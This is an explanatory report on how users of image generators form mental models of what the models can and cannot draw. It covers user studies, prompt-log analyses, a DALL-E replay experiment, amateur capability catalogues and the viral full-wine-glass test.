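# How Users of Image Generators Learn What the Models Can and Cannot Do

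## What is a mental model of an image generator?

An image generator makes an image from a written request, called a prompt. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman with a background in architecture who told a generator to zoom in and got an image that wasn't zoomed in. She had believed that a more detailed prompt would produce a more detailed image. Now, with help from a tutorial she had just seen, she guessed that the model had prioritized some of her words and missed others.

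People constantly make guesses like hers because a blank text box gives no hint of what the system behind it can draw. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that users of the company's products make 4 billion images a week. Users try a prompt, look at the result, perhaps compare notes with someone else, and form a working idea of the system, which they use to decide what to try next. Psychologists call this idea a mental model.

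### Mental models and folk theories

The idea of a mental model is decades older than image generators. For *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Donald Norman watched people think aloud while they did arithmetic on pocket calculators, and he distinguished four things. The target system, t, is the machine itself. The conceptual model, C(t), is an accurate and complete account of the machine that an engineer or teacher draws up. The user's mental model, M(t), is what the person has in mind and acts on, and it can be wrong. C(M(t)) is the researcher's account of the user's mental model, which can also be wrong. Any report that "users believe such-and-such about Midjourney" is a C(M(t)), usually pieced together from interviews.

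Norman expected a user's mental model, M(t), to work but not necessarily to be accurate. By this he meant that people can "run" the model in their heads, imagining an action and foreseeing its result. The belief that adding words to a prompt adds detail to the image works in this sense because it yields a prediction, and a failed prediction gives the user a reason to change the model. Norman found that people do keep adjusting their models this way, but they also forget details and apply rules from one device to another that only looks similar.

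Users also have superstitions. Norman's calculator users pressed CLEAR several times before each new problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. Norman thought this fairly sensible, since an extra press takes almost no effort and one rule then covers every calculator. Someone who ends every prompt with the same words ("masterpiece, highly detailed") may be doing much the same thing. Adding the words takes little effort, but a user who always adds them never learns whether they do anything.

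A mental model can be useful for getting results even if it is a poor explanation of how the system works. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) summarises a study of recommendation systems by Kulesza and colleagues, who call a person's grasp of how to use a system a functional mental model and their grasp of how it works a structural one. "Put the main subject first" is functional advice, and it could be sound even if the structural claim behind it, that the network gives more weight to early words, were false.

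Folk theories are closely related to mental models. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), in *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, define them as "non-authoritative conceptions of the world that develop among non-professionals and circulate informally". They interviewed 40 Facebook users about how the site chooses the posts in its News Feed and found ten folk theories, including one that Facebook treats "loud" and "quiet" posters differently. The interviewees based plans on these theories, whether or not the theories were true. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) compares Eslami and colleagues' definition with three others. All four describe informal knowledge, but they differ on how far a folk theory has to explain causes.

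In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues describe a mental model as a functional blueprint of how someone thinks a system works, and a folk theory as a looser, less mechanical set of guiding beliefs about the whole system. The distinction is not sharp. For image generators, the more useful difference is probably that folk theories circulate among people, as Eslami's definition says, while a mental model belongs to one person. A folk theory can remain on a forum long after whoever first posted it has stopped believing it. Users take folk theories into their own mental models, often without testing them, and judge them by how useful they are. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues call a theory "good enough" for someone if it helps that person reach their goals.

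### Three gulfs

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) introduced two of the standard terms for the problems people have using machines. The gulf of execution is the distance from what a person wants to the commands and controls that would get it. The gulf of evaluation is the distance from what the system has produced back to the person's goals, which depends on how easily they can see what happened and whether it helped.

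Liu and colleagues observed the gulf of execution in their first round of interviews, with eight artists and hobbyists who were trying the image tool Leonardo AI. The tool has a "creativity strength" setting, which controls how far the image can depart from the user's uploaded sketch. One participant said it would be very helpful to know what the setting meant. Another admitted not knowing half the terms on the screen and just typing in the box that looked like it was for typing. Both could have had a clear picture in mind and still not have known which control would produce it.

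The gulf of evaluation appears when users can see that an image is wrong but can't tell why by looking at it. In a later study with 17 people, Liu and colleagues heard several participants blame their own prompts; one said that the AI had "tried its best". The prompts may have been at fault, but a wrong image can look the same whether the cause was the wording, bad luck or a real limit of the model. Users choose what to try next based on the cause they assume, so a person who blames the wording will rewrite the prompt and may never think of running the old one again.

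In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue that systems that accept ordinary language shrink the gulf of execution, since there are no commands to learn, but leave people with a new difficulty. They call it the gulf of envisioning, the distance between a vague first intention and a prompt that anticipates what the system can do with it. They had text-writing systems in mind and split the gulf into three gaps. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) turned those gaps into questionnaire items for users of image generators.

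A user who wants an image of a room can face three gaps. In the capability gap, they have not worked out which version of the task the system can carry out, such as a photograph of a corner or a plan with correct measurements. In the instruction gap, they know they want low evening light from the left but cannot find words that produce it. In the intentionality gap, the generator produces a pleasant room, but they cannot tell whether it is the room they wanted because they never decided what they wanted. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish this from the gulf of evaluation, in which the system's feedback is unclear rather than the user's intention. A user with unclear intentions has no good way to judge whether the generator can do better.

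A capability test, a prompt chosen to find out whether a model can do something, works only if the tester has decided beforehand what a correct picture would look like. "Six apples in a row" can therefore be used as a test, but "my ideal room" can't, because it has no right answer.

### How an image generator works

An image generator works in two phases, and confusing them causes a lot of trouble. *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) calls them training time, when the system learns from large datasets, and inference time, when it applies what it has learned to make new output. "Generation" is a plainer word for the second phase.

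Developers train an image generator on an enormous number of images paired with text that describes them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists publicly available internet material and data from partners among its sources. Training gradually adjusts a neural network's weights, a huge set of numbers, until the network's output fits these pairs. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024), a legal paper on who counts as the author of a generated image, stresses that the process is statistical and that the training data strongly shape the output. The network learns patterns from the whole collection rather than storing a catalogue of separate objects. When Liu and colleagues drafted an explanation in which users clicked on a sofa or a rug to read its attributes, two computer vision researchers objected that it would give people the wrong idea about this.

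An image generator's weights stay fixed during generation, so the model does not learn from a failed prompt. If a second attempt in the same chat goes better, that may be because the earlier messages are now part of the input, or it may be luck. The model also does not look up its training images as it generates, although its weights can be enough to reproduce quite closely some images that appeared many times in the training data.

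The best-known method of generation is diffusion, which Stable Diffusion uses. In training, the developers' program takes an image with its caption and mixes in random noise:

noisy image = a × image + b × noise

As the noise level rises, a shrinks and b grows until the image is almost entirely noise. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. The program measures the squared difference between that estimate and the true noise, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats this over a vast number of examples.

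Generation runs the process in reverse. The system starts from pure noise. Guided by the user's prompt, the network estimates the noise in the image, the system removes a portion of it, and the cycle repeats, often a few dozen times, until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image and expands it to full size at the end. Early versions use CLIP, a separate network that learned to match images with captions, to convert the prompt into the numbers that guide each step.

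Many diffusion systems also exaggerate the influence of the prompt. At each step they make one estimate with the prompt and one without it, then combine them:

final estimate = without + s × (with − without)

A larger s pushes the picture harder towards the prompt, but usually makes the results less varied. Tutorial writers call s the "CFG scale" and tell people to adjust it, often without explaining what it is.

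Other generators build the image inside a multimodal language model, a single network that handles both text and pictures. Commonly, the model represents the image as a long series of coded pieces, called tokens, and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts the next word. Some designs then pass the result to a diffusion stage, which produces the final pixels. Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which method a product uses. According to Build Fast with AI (2026), a company blog, OpenAI's researchers declined to say whether GPT Image 2 works by diffusion or token by token. So a user who explains one of its failures by "how diffusion works" may be describing a method the model doesn't use.

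Either way, chance plays a part. The seed is the random starting point of a generation. In a diffusion model it fixes the initial noise, while in a token-by-token model it governs the random choices among likely next pieces. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, the image should be the same or very nearly the same. With a new seed, the same prompt can give a different composition, and a mistake can appear or vanish. Many chat products hide the seed and pick a new one every time, so users may not realise how much of what they see is due to chance. *PrompTHis* (2024) offers some evidence of this. In its study of a tool that maps a user's prompts and images, every participant said that seeing the images from one prompt marked as a group made them more aware of how stable or unstable that prompt was.

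In many products, a chat assistant also sits between the user and the image model. It may expand or reword the prompt before passing it on, so the image model may never receive the words the user typed. A filter may change or block the request as well. Some users have discovered this prompt rewriting through their own probing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can reason about a basic prompt and use live web search data before producing the final image. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro shares this core capability. A web search can therefore come before the drawing, although the network does not draw by finding pictures on the web and combining them, as many people believe.

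### Three claims about a failure

Users often go from "it got this wrong" to "it gets this wrong" to "it can't do this" without any new evidence, even though these claims need different amounts of support.

One bad picture is enough to show that the model failed this time, with one prompt, one seed and one version of the product. It is weak evidence of what the model can usually do. A model that gets close-ups right seven times in ten will still disappoint about three people in ten on their first try, and any of them may post the result.

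"The model usually fails" is a claim about how often the model fails, so to check it, a user must run the same prompt repeatedly with different seeds and decide beforehand what counts as a success. Researchers do this on a larger scale with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule that lets them compare models.

The claim that *the model cannot do it* covers every seed and every reasonable wording, including untried ones. Failures can't strictly prove it, although many varied failures can make it likely. A single clear success from the prompt alone refutes it, even if the model still usually fails. The claim also depends on what "the model" refers to, because an image model may be capable of a picture even when a filter blocks it or the assistant rewords the prompt into a different request. The claim also needs a date. OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026 and Images 2.6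 in November, so a "ChatGPT can't draw that" from the spring is a claim about an older system.

The model's failure to follow "zoom in" supports only the weakest of these three claims. The participant's explanation, that the model gave some words priority over others, is a stronger claim than any of them because it proposes a cause. To test it, she would have had to keep the instruction, vary the words around it and run each version several times.

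## How do users test what an image generator can do?

Few users run the kind of test that would have settled the "zoom in" question. Most try a prompt, look at the result, and either change something or move on. The best record of this comes from Midjourney, whose users typed their prompts for years into public channels on the chat platform Discord, where anyone could read them and see the images.

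Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, took 169,620 English prompts that users wrote in one of these channels over about five weeks in early 2023. They sorted them into 107,051 threads, each a run of prompts aimed at the same picture. The average thread had 1.58 prompts, and only 645 threads reached ten. One might expect more persistence from experienced users, but Lin (2025), in *Learning to Prompt*, followed 500 heavy users of Midjourney and found that their median session was also a single prompt. (The mean was 12, but a few sessions of more than 10,000 prompts, probably automated, pull it up.)

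When users stop after one prompt, the logs don't show whether they liked the image or gave up. Midjourney returns four images for each prompt, so even these users get a small idea of how much the results vary.

### Small changes

Users who continue mostly edit their previous prompt. In one session that Lin quotes, the user first asked for a close-up of a book cover on a beach on a rainy day. The user then removed the rain and laid the book in the sand in the second prompt, added an hourglass in the third, and made the hourglass small in the fourth. The last edit is close to a proper experiment because only one word changed, though the seed presumably changed too. The second prompt is much less informative because the user changed both the weather and the book's position.

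Lin found that, across sessions, prompts grow longer and become more like the final prompt. People tend to start by editing words near the beginning, which many Midjourney users believe matter most, and edit words near the end later. Some users instead simplify their prompts, removing descriptions until the picture improves.

Another common piece of advice on forums is to keep running the same prompt until a good image turns up. This is a sensible way to get a picture, but it shows users only that the model can produce one, not how often it does, because they stop at the first success and probably forget how many failures came before it.

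Looking at the images between tries seems to save users a lot of work. Lin built a statistical model of how users search for a good landscape prompt, then simulated users who had to fix their list of prompts in advance and could not reorder it after seeing results. The simulated users needed 313% more prompts to get as far as the real users. The figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

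Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied whether users' edits change prompts in a consistent direction. They treated Midjourney's command for enlarging an image, which users gave for 25% of prompts, as a rough sign of satisfaction. Those prompts averaged 16.7 words, against 14.8 for the rest. They also had a higher share of what the researchers call magic words, such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which add nothing to the scene. In the 645 longest threads, prompts had also become longer and more repetitive by the tenth try, with more magic words.

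Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Users may notice from the image that they left something out of the prompt, and add it. Or they may gradually adopt a style of writing that gets better images from Midjourney, perhaps without noticing. The researchers cite the magic words as part of their evidence for the second explanation.

The words users add to their prompts are weaker evidence of learning from the images than they look, because online communities were already recommending those words. A user who adds "8K" on the eighth try may be following a forum rather than responding to the images. The effects are also small. A language model trained to guess from the prompt alone whether the user had asked for a larger version was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

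### Is the prompt at fault, or the model?

Mahdavi Goloujeh, Sullivan and Magerko (2024), in *Is It AI or Is It Me*, interviewed 19 people who already used a text-to-image tool and found that they struggled to align the system with their intentions and had to master prompt writing. The paper's title expresses the gulf of evaluation in a user's words.

Users do not always admit that they are stuck. In the 17 sessions that Liu and colleagues ran, one participant had to turn a sketch into a picture with a cat, but his first few images had no cat. He rated himself "not confused" on the questionnaire, but said in the interview that the task had been "a little bit confusing". Another participant's images did not match her prompts, but she was confident that she could "eventually get the image right" if she kept trying.

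She may have been correct, but a user who blames the prompt for every failure will never discover the model's limits, and one who blames the model after a single bad image may miss wording that works.

Blaming the prompt for a disappointing image is often partly fair. Kreminski and Chung (2024), two researchers at Midjourney, describe a problem they call underexpression. A short prompt contains far less information than a picture, so the system has to fill in the rest, and the result often conflicts with wishes the user never stated. Someone who asks for "a dog in a living room" may be annoyed to get a poodle, but a poodle fits the prompt.

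A user can narrow down the cause fairly easily. Running the same prompt again shows whether the fault comes and goes. If the cat never appears, the user can ask for only a cat. If that works, they can add the rest of the request back piece by piece until the cat disappears again. Nobody in these studies seems to have been taught to do this, and many users turn to other people's prompts instead, as Mahdavi Goloujeh, Sullivan and Magerko found among Midjourney users in *The Social Construction of Generative AI Prompts*.

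### Why some people refuse help

Liu and colleagues interviewed eight artists and hobbyists, most of whom learned by trial and error. One, who made posters for his coffee shop, called his method "all try and fail". In the follow-up survey of 159 people, however, 52.8% preferred third-party tutorials such as YouTube videos, 29.6% preferred experimenting, and 13.2% preferred the official tutorials.

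The two results may be compatible. The interviewers watched people use an unfamiliar tool, while the survey respondents stated a preference. Many people who like tutorials will still start clicking when the tool is open. About half the respondents also seldom used digital tools in their art, which could make tutorials more attractive to them.

Nearly all the survey respondents who preferred tutorials had tried technical ones, on subjects like neural networks and diffusion, and roughly half found these unhelpful. The most common reason people gave for avoiding tutorials was confusing terminology (37.0%).

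Liu and colleagues made Peek-Box, a jargon-free tutorial that uses comic-style pictures to explain how a model learns from labelled images and why it may overlook part of a prompt. Each of the 17 participants did four short tasks with the image tool OpenArt, two with Peek-Box and two without, in varying order. Sixteen said Peek-Box helped them understand how the AI handles a text prompt. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.91 with the tutorial and 3.36 without it, and average confusion was 2.33 with it and 2.68 without.

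Four participants nevertheless resisted the tutorial. One said she preferred to "go off my own intuition" and disliked guidance when doing something creative. Another described experimenting as "following my own guidance from inside", yet said he would recommend the tutorial to newcomers in his field. Liu and colleagues compare this with the active user paradox, the old finding that people skip the manual to get on with their work even when reading it would help. They think these participants also wanted the picture to be their own and feared that instructions would steer it.

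For a user with no fixed picture in mind, a misread prompt can be a pleasant surprise, and experimenting is part of making the image. This kind of experimenting is less useful for learning what the model can do, because users don't count a surprise they like as a failure.

Whether a better understanding of AI leads to better prompts is still unclear. One participant in Liu and colleagues' study doubted it: "knowing the background doesn't mean you can get better output". The study's ratings don't test this, since they record how people felt, and the researchers did not score whether anyone predicted the model's behaviour better after the tutorial. Asking people how much they know is not very informative either. Ten of the 17 participants agreed before the tutorial that they understood the inner workings of these tools, but ten described a system that searches the web or fetches pictures from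 a stored collection.

A tutorial can also leave people with a rule that is too broad. After reading that a model may overlook details in a long prompt, one participant concluded that too much information "could overload the AI" and turn a person "into a mess".

Visual literacy, the ability to read pictures and describe how they work, could also matter. Lin found that after version 4 of Midjourney arrived, users wrote more colour and photography terms, such as "shutter speed", and fewer words like "realistic". Lin attributes this to the new version following photographic terms more accurately and producing realistic images by default. Users who know what shutter speed does to a photograph are better able to use the term deliberately, but Lin counted words and did not test users' visual knowledge, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

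### Measuring what people learn by trial

The best evidence that ordinary users learn something useful from trial and error comes from *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025). In December 2023, the researchers recruited people online and showed each person one of 15 target images, such as an architectural photograph or a piece of graphic design, to copy as closely as possible by writing prompts. Participants had 25 minutes and had to make at least ten tries. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top 20%.

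The final sample was 1,893 people, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to one of three systems without telling them which:

- DALL-E 2, OpenAI's older model.
- DALL-E 3, with a hidden instruction telling the language model GPT-4 to pass on the user's prompt unchanged. Some rewriting still got through.
- DALL-E 3 with its normal prompt rewriting, which GPT-4 did without the user seeing it.

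Giving users a target image removes one difficulty of ordinary use, which is not knowing what they want. In *ArtWhisperer*, Vodrahalli and Zou used target images in an online game and recorded more than 50,000 tries.

Jahani and colleagues scored each prompt on ten images generated from it, so that one lucky or unlucky image would not decide the result. They used CLIP to turn each image and the target into lists of numbers, measured how similar the lists were, and averaged the ten scores. A second measure, designed to agree better with human judgement, gave consistent results.

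People who used DALL-E 3 with little rewriting of their prompts scored 0.0164 higher than people who used DALL-E 2 (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), a modest improvement of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the gap grew with successive tries. The extra words seem to have been descriptive, since nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the prompts in both groups.

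The DALL-E 3 group therefore had two advantages, a better model and different prompts. To separate their effects, the researchers ran, or "replayed", each group's prompts on both models. The table shows how each of the four combinations scored relative to the original DALL-E 2 result.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

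The top row shows the effect of changing the model while keeping the prompts the same. Users would have gained this 0.0084, about 51% of the total, from the upgrade if they had kept writing as before. The right-hand column shows the effect of changing the prompts while keeping the model the same, which adds roughly another 0.008, the remaining 49%. The people who wrote the DALL-E 2 prompts had never seen DALL-E 3's results, so they could not have tailored their wording to that model.

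On DALL-E 2, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored only 0.0020 better than the others, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.56), so the new prompts helped little without a model that could make use of them.

The even split therefore also depends on the order of the steps. If we change the prompts first and the model second, the prompts account for 0.0020 of the gain and the model for the other 0.0144, or about 88%. Both orders are valid. Much of the gain came from having the new prompts and the new model together, and any division into two shares has to include that joint part in one share or both. Jahani and colleagues' order is practical because it measures how much someone loses by keeping their old prompts when they move to a new model.

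Lin ran a similar replay on Midjourney versions 3 and 4 and attributed 73% of the change in the images to prompts, 20% to the model and 7% to the two together. These figures are not comparable with the ones above because Lin measured how much the content of the images changed, regardless of whether they improved. Lin also had to pair each old prompt with the most similar new one, often from a different user who may have wanted a different picture. Some of the 73% is therefore probably a change in what people were asking for. Jahani and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same targets.

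Prompt rewriting undid 58% of the gain (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The group whose prompts GPT-4 reworded still beat the DALL-E 2 group, but only by 0.0069. The researchers read the reworded prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. Such changes make it harder to copy a particular image, though they might be harmless or even helpful for someone who just wants an attractive one. They also make trial and error less informative, since a user who changes one word may get a different picture because GPT-4 changed a dozen others.

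Did skilled users do most of the adapting? Jahani and colleagues began with a simple formula in which image quality is 1 − e^(−θsx). Here θ is the capacity of the model, s is the user's skill and x is the effort they put into prompting. If each unit of effort costs k, a user who weighs quality against effort will settle at a quality of

1 − k / (θs)

If k = 0.1 and a weak model has capacity θ = 0.5, a user with skill 1 reaches 0.8 and a user with skill 0.5 reaches 0.6. If the model's capacity doubles, they reach 0.9 and 0.8, so the gap between them halves. In the experiment, weaker performers gained more from DALL-E 3, as predicted. The researchers also expected skilled people to gain more from changing their prompts, but they found no clear difference. Non-experts seem able to adapt to a model too, although the study could have missed a small advantage for skilled users.

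These results are evidence about participants' habits. Within 25 minutes and without instruction, participants came to write prompts that suited the model they were using. The researchers scored the images but did not ask participants what the model could or couldn't draw. A participant could do well by describing the target in increasing detail without forming any opinion about DALL-E 3's limits, or while holding a wrong one. The researchers also didn't identify which changes to the prompts helped, so even a participant with a clear theory of their own success might have credited the wrong words.

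### From trying to testing

A participant in that experiment could forget a failed prompt as soon as they found a better one. Someone who wants to know what a model can do has to keep track of the failures and also test prompts for pictures they don't need.

People find it difficult to test a model systematically, at least with text. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) followed ten people as they tried to build a chatbot by writing instructions for the language model GPT-3. The software let them check how the chatbot handled unexpected messages. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, four of the ten were professional programmers and three were amateurs, so most had some experience of finding faults in a system. The researchers still concluded that people explored prompts "opportunistically" and struggled to make "robust, systematic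 progress". The study involved only a text chatbot, but users of image generators are also tempted to explore this way, because one good result is even easier to recognise and enjoy when it is an image.

Some amateurs test deliberately. In 2022 Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg got access to DALL-E 2, spent probably dozens of hours testing it, and published *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* on the forum LessWrong. The post lists the model's strengths and weaknesses, with examples. DALL-E 2 was good at food, cute animals, jewellery and famous painting styles, but bad at spelling, unfamiliar objects and scenes with two distinct characters.

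DALL-E 2 could draw one character with a list of traits, but when a prompt described two, it tended to mix up which character had which hair, age or sex. Perhaps it hadn't learned the characters well enough. To test this, Dixon-Luinenburg, an amateur, used Captain America and Iron Man, having already confirmed that DALL-E 2 could draw each separately. When a prompt included both, the model blended them, so the difficulty probably lay in combining the characters.

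Some pairs did work, such as a man and a woman, or one person with red hair and one with blue. Dixon-Luinenburg noticed that these successes were weaker evidence than they seemed. If a prompt asks for two people who differ in only one trait, a model that assigns the traits at random will still get the picture right, because it doesn't matter which person gets the red hair. To test whether the model can keep each person's traits together, the prompt has to make the two people differ in at least two traits, such as an old woman with red hair and a young man with blue hair.

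Other entries in the catalogue instead record repeated attempts at a single image. Someone on Twitter had failed to generate two dogs dressed as Roman soldiers on a pirate ship, looking at New York City through a spyglass. Dixon-Luinenburg tried for half an hour and also failed, but could get either New York and the ship or the dogs with their uniforms and spyglasses. At least half an hour of attempts to generate a woman whose eyes were full of stars also failed. A request for a dress made of Kermit the Frog toys repeatedly produced a Kermit toy wearing a dress.

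In the pirate ship case, two people failed independently. Testers also tried hardest to succeed in these cases, so a simple change of wording is less likely to have fixed them.

The catalogue also records successes near the model's limits. DALL-E 2 could reliably write "STOP" on a stop sign, though it could hardly spell anything else. Given only a list of eight objects, including a ceiling fan and a rug, it consistently drew at least seven of them in a sensible room. Readers know the prompt and what counted as a success in these tests, and could have repeated them.

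For most entries, Dixon-Luinenburg's post doesn't give the number of images made or the fraction that failed. It relies on words like "sometimes" and "often", and doesn't address the statistical question of how many tries a small test needs. Dixon-Luinenburg was also hoping to make "some epic art", and acknowledges that the best fantasy pictures took some cherry-picking. *Playing with DALL·E 2*, another amateur's account, contains a similar warning, but its author began with a hypothesis that the model would do better with things that are easy to find on the internet. Testing could prove that hypothesis wrong, which is an advantage over a list of interesting results gathered afterwards.

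Some amateur catalogues focus on style rather than limits. The fan-made *DALL·E 2 Prompt Engineering Guide* by rendo1 and luc (2022) shows what DALL-E 2 did with words that people add to prompts. It helps users choose a style, but they would not learn from it that putting two characters in one scene causes trouble.

Even a careful list of failures can mix restrictions the developer chose with technical limits. Dixon-Luinenburg listed realistic faces as a weakness of DALL-E 2 but suspected that OpenAI had limited them deliberately to prevent fake pictures of celebrities. The writer Gwern, replying in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, agreed that OpenAI had chosen to limit faces and said the same of anime. Gwern argued that the garbled text and muddled scenes had technical causes that larger models and known methods would fix. Google soon announced a new model, Imagen, whose sample images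 contained readable text. Dixon-Luinenburg's post was a fair guide to what people could get from DALL-E 2 that spring, but not to what image generators in general could do soon afterwards.

Dixon-Luinenburg also invited readers to suggest prompts in the comments, so people without access to DALL-E 2 could have their ideas tested.

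## How do failures and workarounds spread, and do the workarounds work?

The kind of exchange that Dixon-Luinenburg invited in the comments under one post also happens on Reddit, at a much larger scale. In a separate study from the Peek-Box one, *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) collected 122,506 posts and about 1.55 million comments containing AI-related keywords. These were written in 80 Reddit forums (subreddits) between April 2022 and February 2025. Some of the forums are for artists in general and others are for particular tools, including ChatGPT, so some of the discussion is about text rather than images.

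The researchers ran a topic model, which groups posts by the words that tend to occur together, and merged the groups into six themes.

| Theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Complaints about tools | 26.2% |
| Setup and getting started | 23.8% |
| Training models and customising workflows | 13.3% |
| Wider reflections on AI | 11.2% |
| Sharing, feedback and community | 7.1% |
| Writing and refining prompts | 6.7% |

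People mostly want to get the tool working, and little of their discussion is prompt advice. The researchers also read 900 conversations by hand, of which 810 were about AI. In 125 of these (15.4%), people were working out what a model could do: 46 reported a limitation, 30 discussed how models work inside, 26 described a test and 23 praised a success. People ran 19 of the 26 tests out of curiosity and only seven to find out whether a model could do a particular job.

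The 15.4% is probably too high for Reddit as a whole, because the researchers drew 150 conversations from each theme regardless of its size. When they had a language model label the full collection, the share was roughly 4–7%. But these figures exclude requests for help, which the researchers counted separately. Of the 284 requests in the sample, 64 asked whether a tool could do something at all, which is also a question about limits. One person, for example, asked whether any face enhancer could handle a face turned away from the camera.

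A failure and its explanation often appear in the same thread. One user asked why DALL-E turned the lettering in a logo into gibberish with vaguely Scandinavian characters, and commenters replied that the AI had learned from images, not text. A reader could learn about the failure and a folk theory explaining it without generating any images.

Liu and colleagues found that some subreddits use automatic comments to ask posters to disclose their input, such as "If it's a DALL·E image, reply with the prompt used." Readers who have the prompt can run the test themselves instead of relying on the picture and the poster's account of it.

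What people post also depends on the community. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts*, Han and Iliadis (2024) took the top 500 posts from each of three subreddits over a month in the winter of 2023–24 and analysed those with at least an average number of comments. In r/StableDiffusion, people traded models, settings and working methods. Members of r/midjourney showed off images and discussed prompts, but were less interested in technical detail. In r/weirddalle, people competed to make the funniest or strangest picture, such as Batman's car made out of raw beef.

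Han and Iliadis suggest that access explains part of the difference, since anyone can download and retrain Stable Diffusion, while Midjourney's models are closed. The difference probably also affects how users respond to failures. Users of r/StableDiffusion might treat a mangled hand as a technical problem to fix, while users of r/weirddalle might treat it as a joke, which they can share without explanation. The study can't confirm this because it looked at popular posts and didn't follow individual failures from one place to another.

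### The full glass of wine

The Reddit data end in February 2025, just as the full wine glass was becoming a common test. Alex O'Connor, who makes videos about philosophy, had released one called "Why Can't ChatGPT Draw a Full Glass of Wine?" According to Video Highlight's machine-made summary of the video, O'Connor repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a glass of red wine filled to the brim and kept getting one about half full. Asking for an orange liquid didn't help. His explanation was that the training data probably contained very few pictures of full wine glasses.

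O'Connor then connected the failure to David Hume, the 18th-century philosopher. Hume divided the contents of the mind into impressions, which are direct experiences such as seeing a hand, and ideas, which are fainter copies such as picturing the hand later. We can build a complex idea from parts, so someone who has seen a horse and a horn can imagine a unicorn. A simple idea has no parts, so on Hume's theory a person must have had the matching impression first to have one.

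Hume himself supplied a counterexample. Suppose a person has seen every shade of blue but one, and someone lays out the shades in order, leaving a gap for the missing one. Hume thought this person could imagine the missing shade, even though it would be a simple idea that didn't come from an impression.

O'Connor tried this on ChatGPT by having it make a range of blues, remove one and work out the missing colour from the rest. It produced a matching shade by blending the two neighbours. O'Connor concluded that the missing shade may be a complex idea after all, made by mixing, in which case it does not refute Hume. The same method fails for wine, because blending a picture of an empty glass with one of a full glass gives a ghostly overlay, not a glass that is a quarter full. People can easily imagine a glass filled to any level, so O'Connor suggested that humans may have an inborn capacity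 for abstraction that ChatGPT lacks.

The comparison is entertaining but loose. ChatGPT was never in the position of Hume's observer, because removing a blue from one chart does not remove it from everything the model learned in training. The full wine glass is also an odd example of a missing simple idea. A huge collection of training pictures presumably includes plenty of wine glasses and plenty of brimming mugs, so a brimming wine glass seems more like the unicorn, a new combination of familiar parts. If so, the model failed to combine those parts, much like DALL-E 2's trouble with Captain America and Iron Man.

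The video spread quickly. On 1 March 2025, a commenter on the linguistics blog Language Log mentioned it under the post *Another elephant in the room* (2025), describing it as an "over-long" YouTube video "from a few days ago". On OpenAI's forum, people in the thread *Why Can’t ChatGPT: Draw a Full Glass of Wine?* tried the prompt, posted their results and argued about the cause.

Most of their explanations involved the training data. One poster blamed a shortage of images showing how surface tension makes the liquid bulge at the rim. Another described a "template" effect, close to what this report calls a learned default, in which a subject that nearly always looks one way in photographs keeps looking that way whatever the prompt. A forum thread could not establish whether missing training images explain the failure.

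One poster objected to the test: "A full glass of wine is a half full glass of wine." Restaurants do pour wine that way, so a half-full glass is a reasonable reading of the short prompt. The objection doesn't apply to people who asked for wine up to the brim and still got half a glass, as O'Connor did.

The thread also filled up with workarounds:

- One poster suggested a "barbarian troll mug", on the theory that trolls don't care about spills.
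- Another reminisced about working at a Renaissance fair and asked for a souvenir-style glass full to the brim.
- A third asked for wine overflowing the glass, then for more wine, then for a version without the excess.
- A fourth tried a row of increasingly full glasses, then millilitre marks, then describing a wine glass while calling it a beer mug, and finally succeeded with what they called "gross overexaggeration".

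The troll mug workaround produces a full vessel by replacing the wine glass, so it doesn't overcome the limit. The exaggerated prompt is more interesting because the poster still wanted a wine glass. But the poster stopped at the first success, so luck could have played a part.

A few people in the thread reported that the task was not hard, and one called it "very easy". The evidence therefore suggests that ChatGPT usually failed in early 2025, but not always. Retellings left out the exceptions. Liverpool Hope University's *Expert comment*, for example, described the result as a half-filled glass "every single time".

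### After the wine glass was filled

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, part of its GPT-4o model, in the last week of March 2025. People immediately asked it for a full glass of wine. jemodusuntv's *I Asked ChatGPT for a Full Glass of Wine* (2025), a blog's reworded copy of a technology article, reports that the new ChatGPT filled the glass fairly reliably, while Google's Imagen 3, xAI's Grok 3, Microsoft's Copilot and the Flux model failed with the same prompt. A poster on the OpenAI forum later pointed out that *Why Can’t ChatGPT* was an old thread about DALL-E, said the problem seemed to be gone and proposed closing the discussion.

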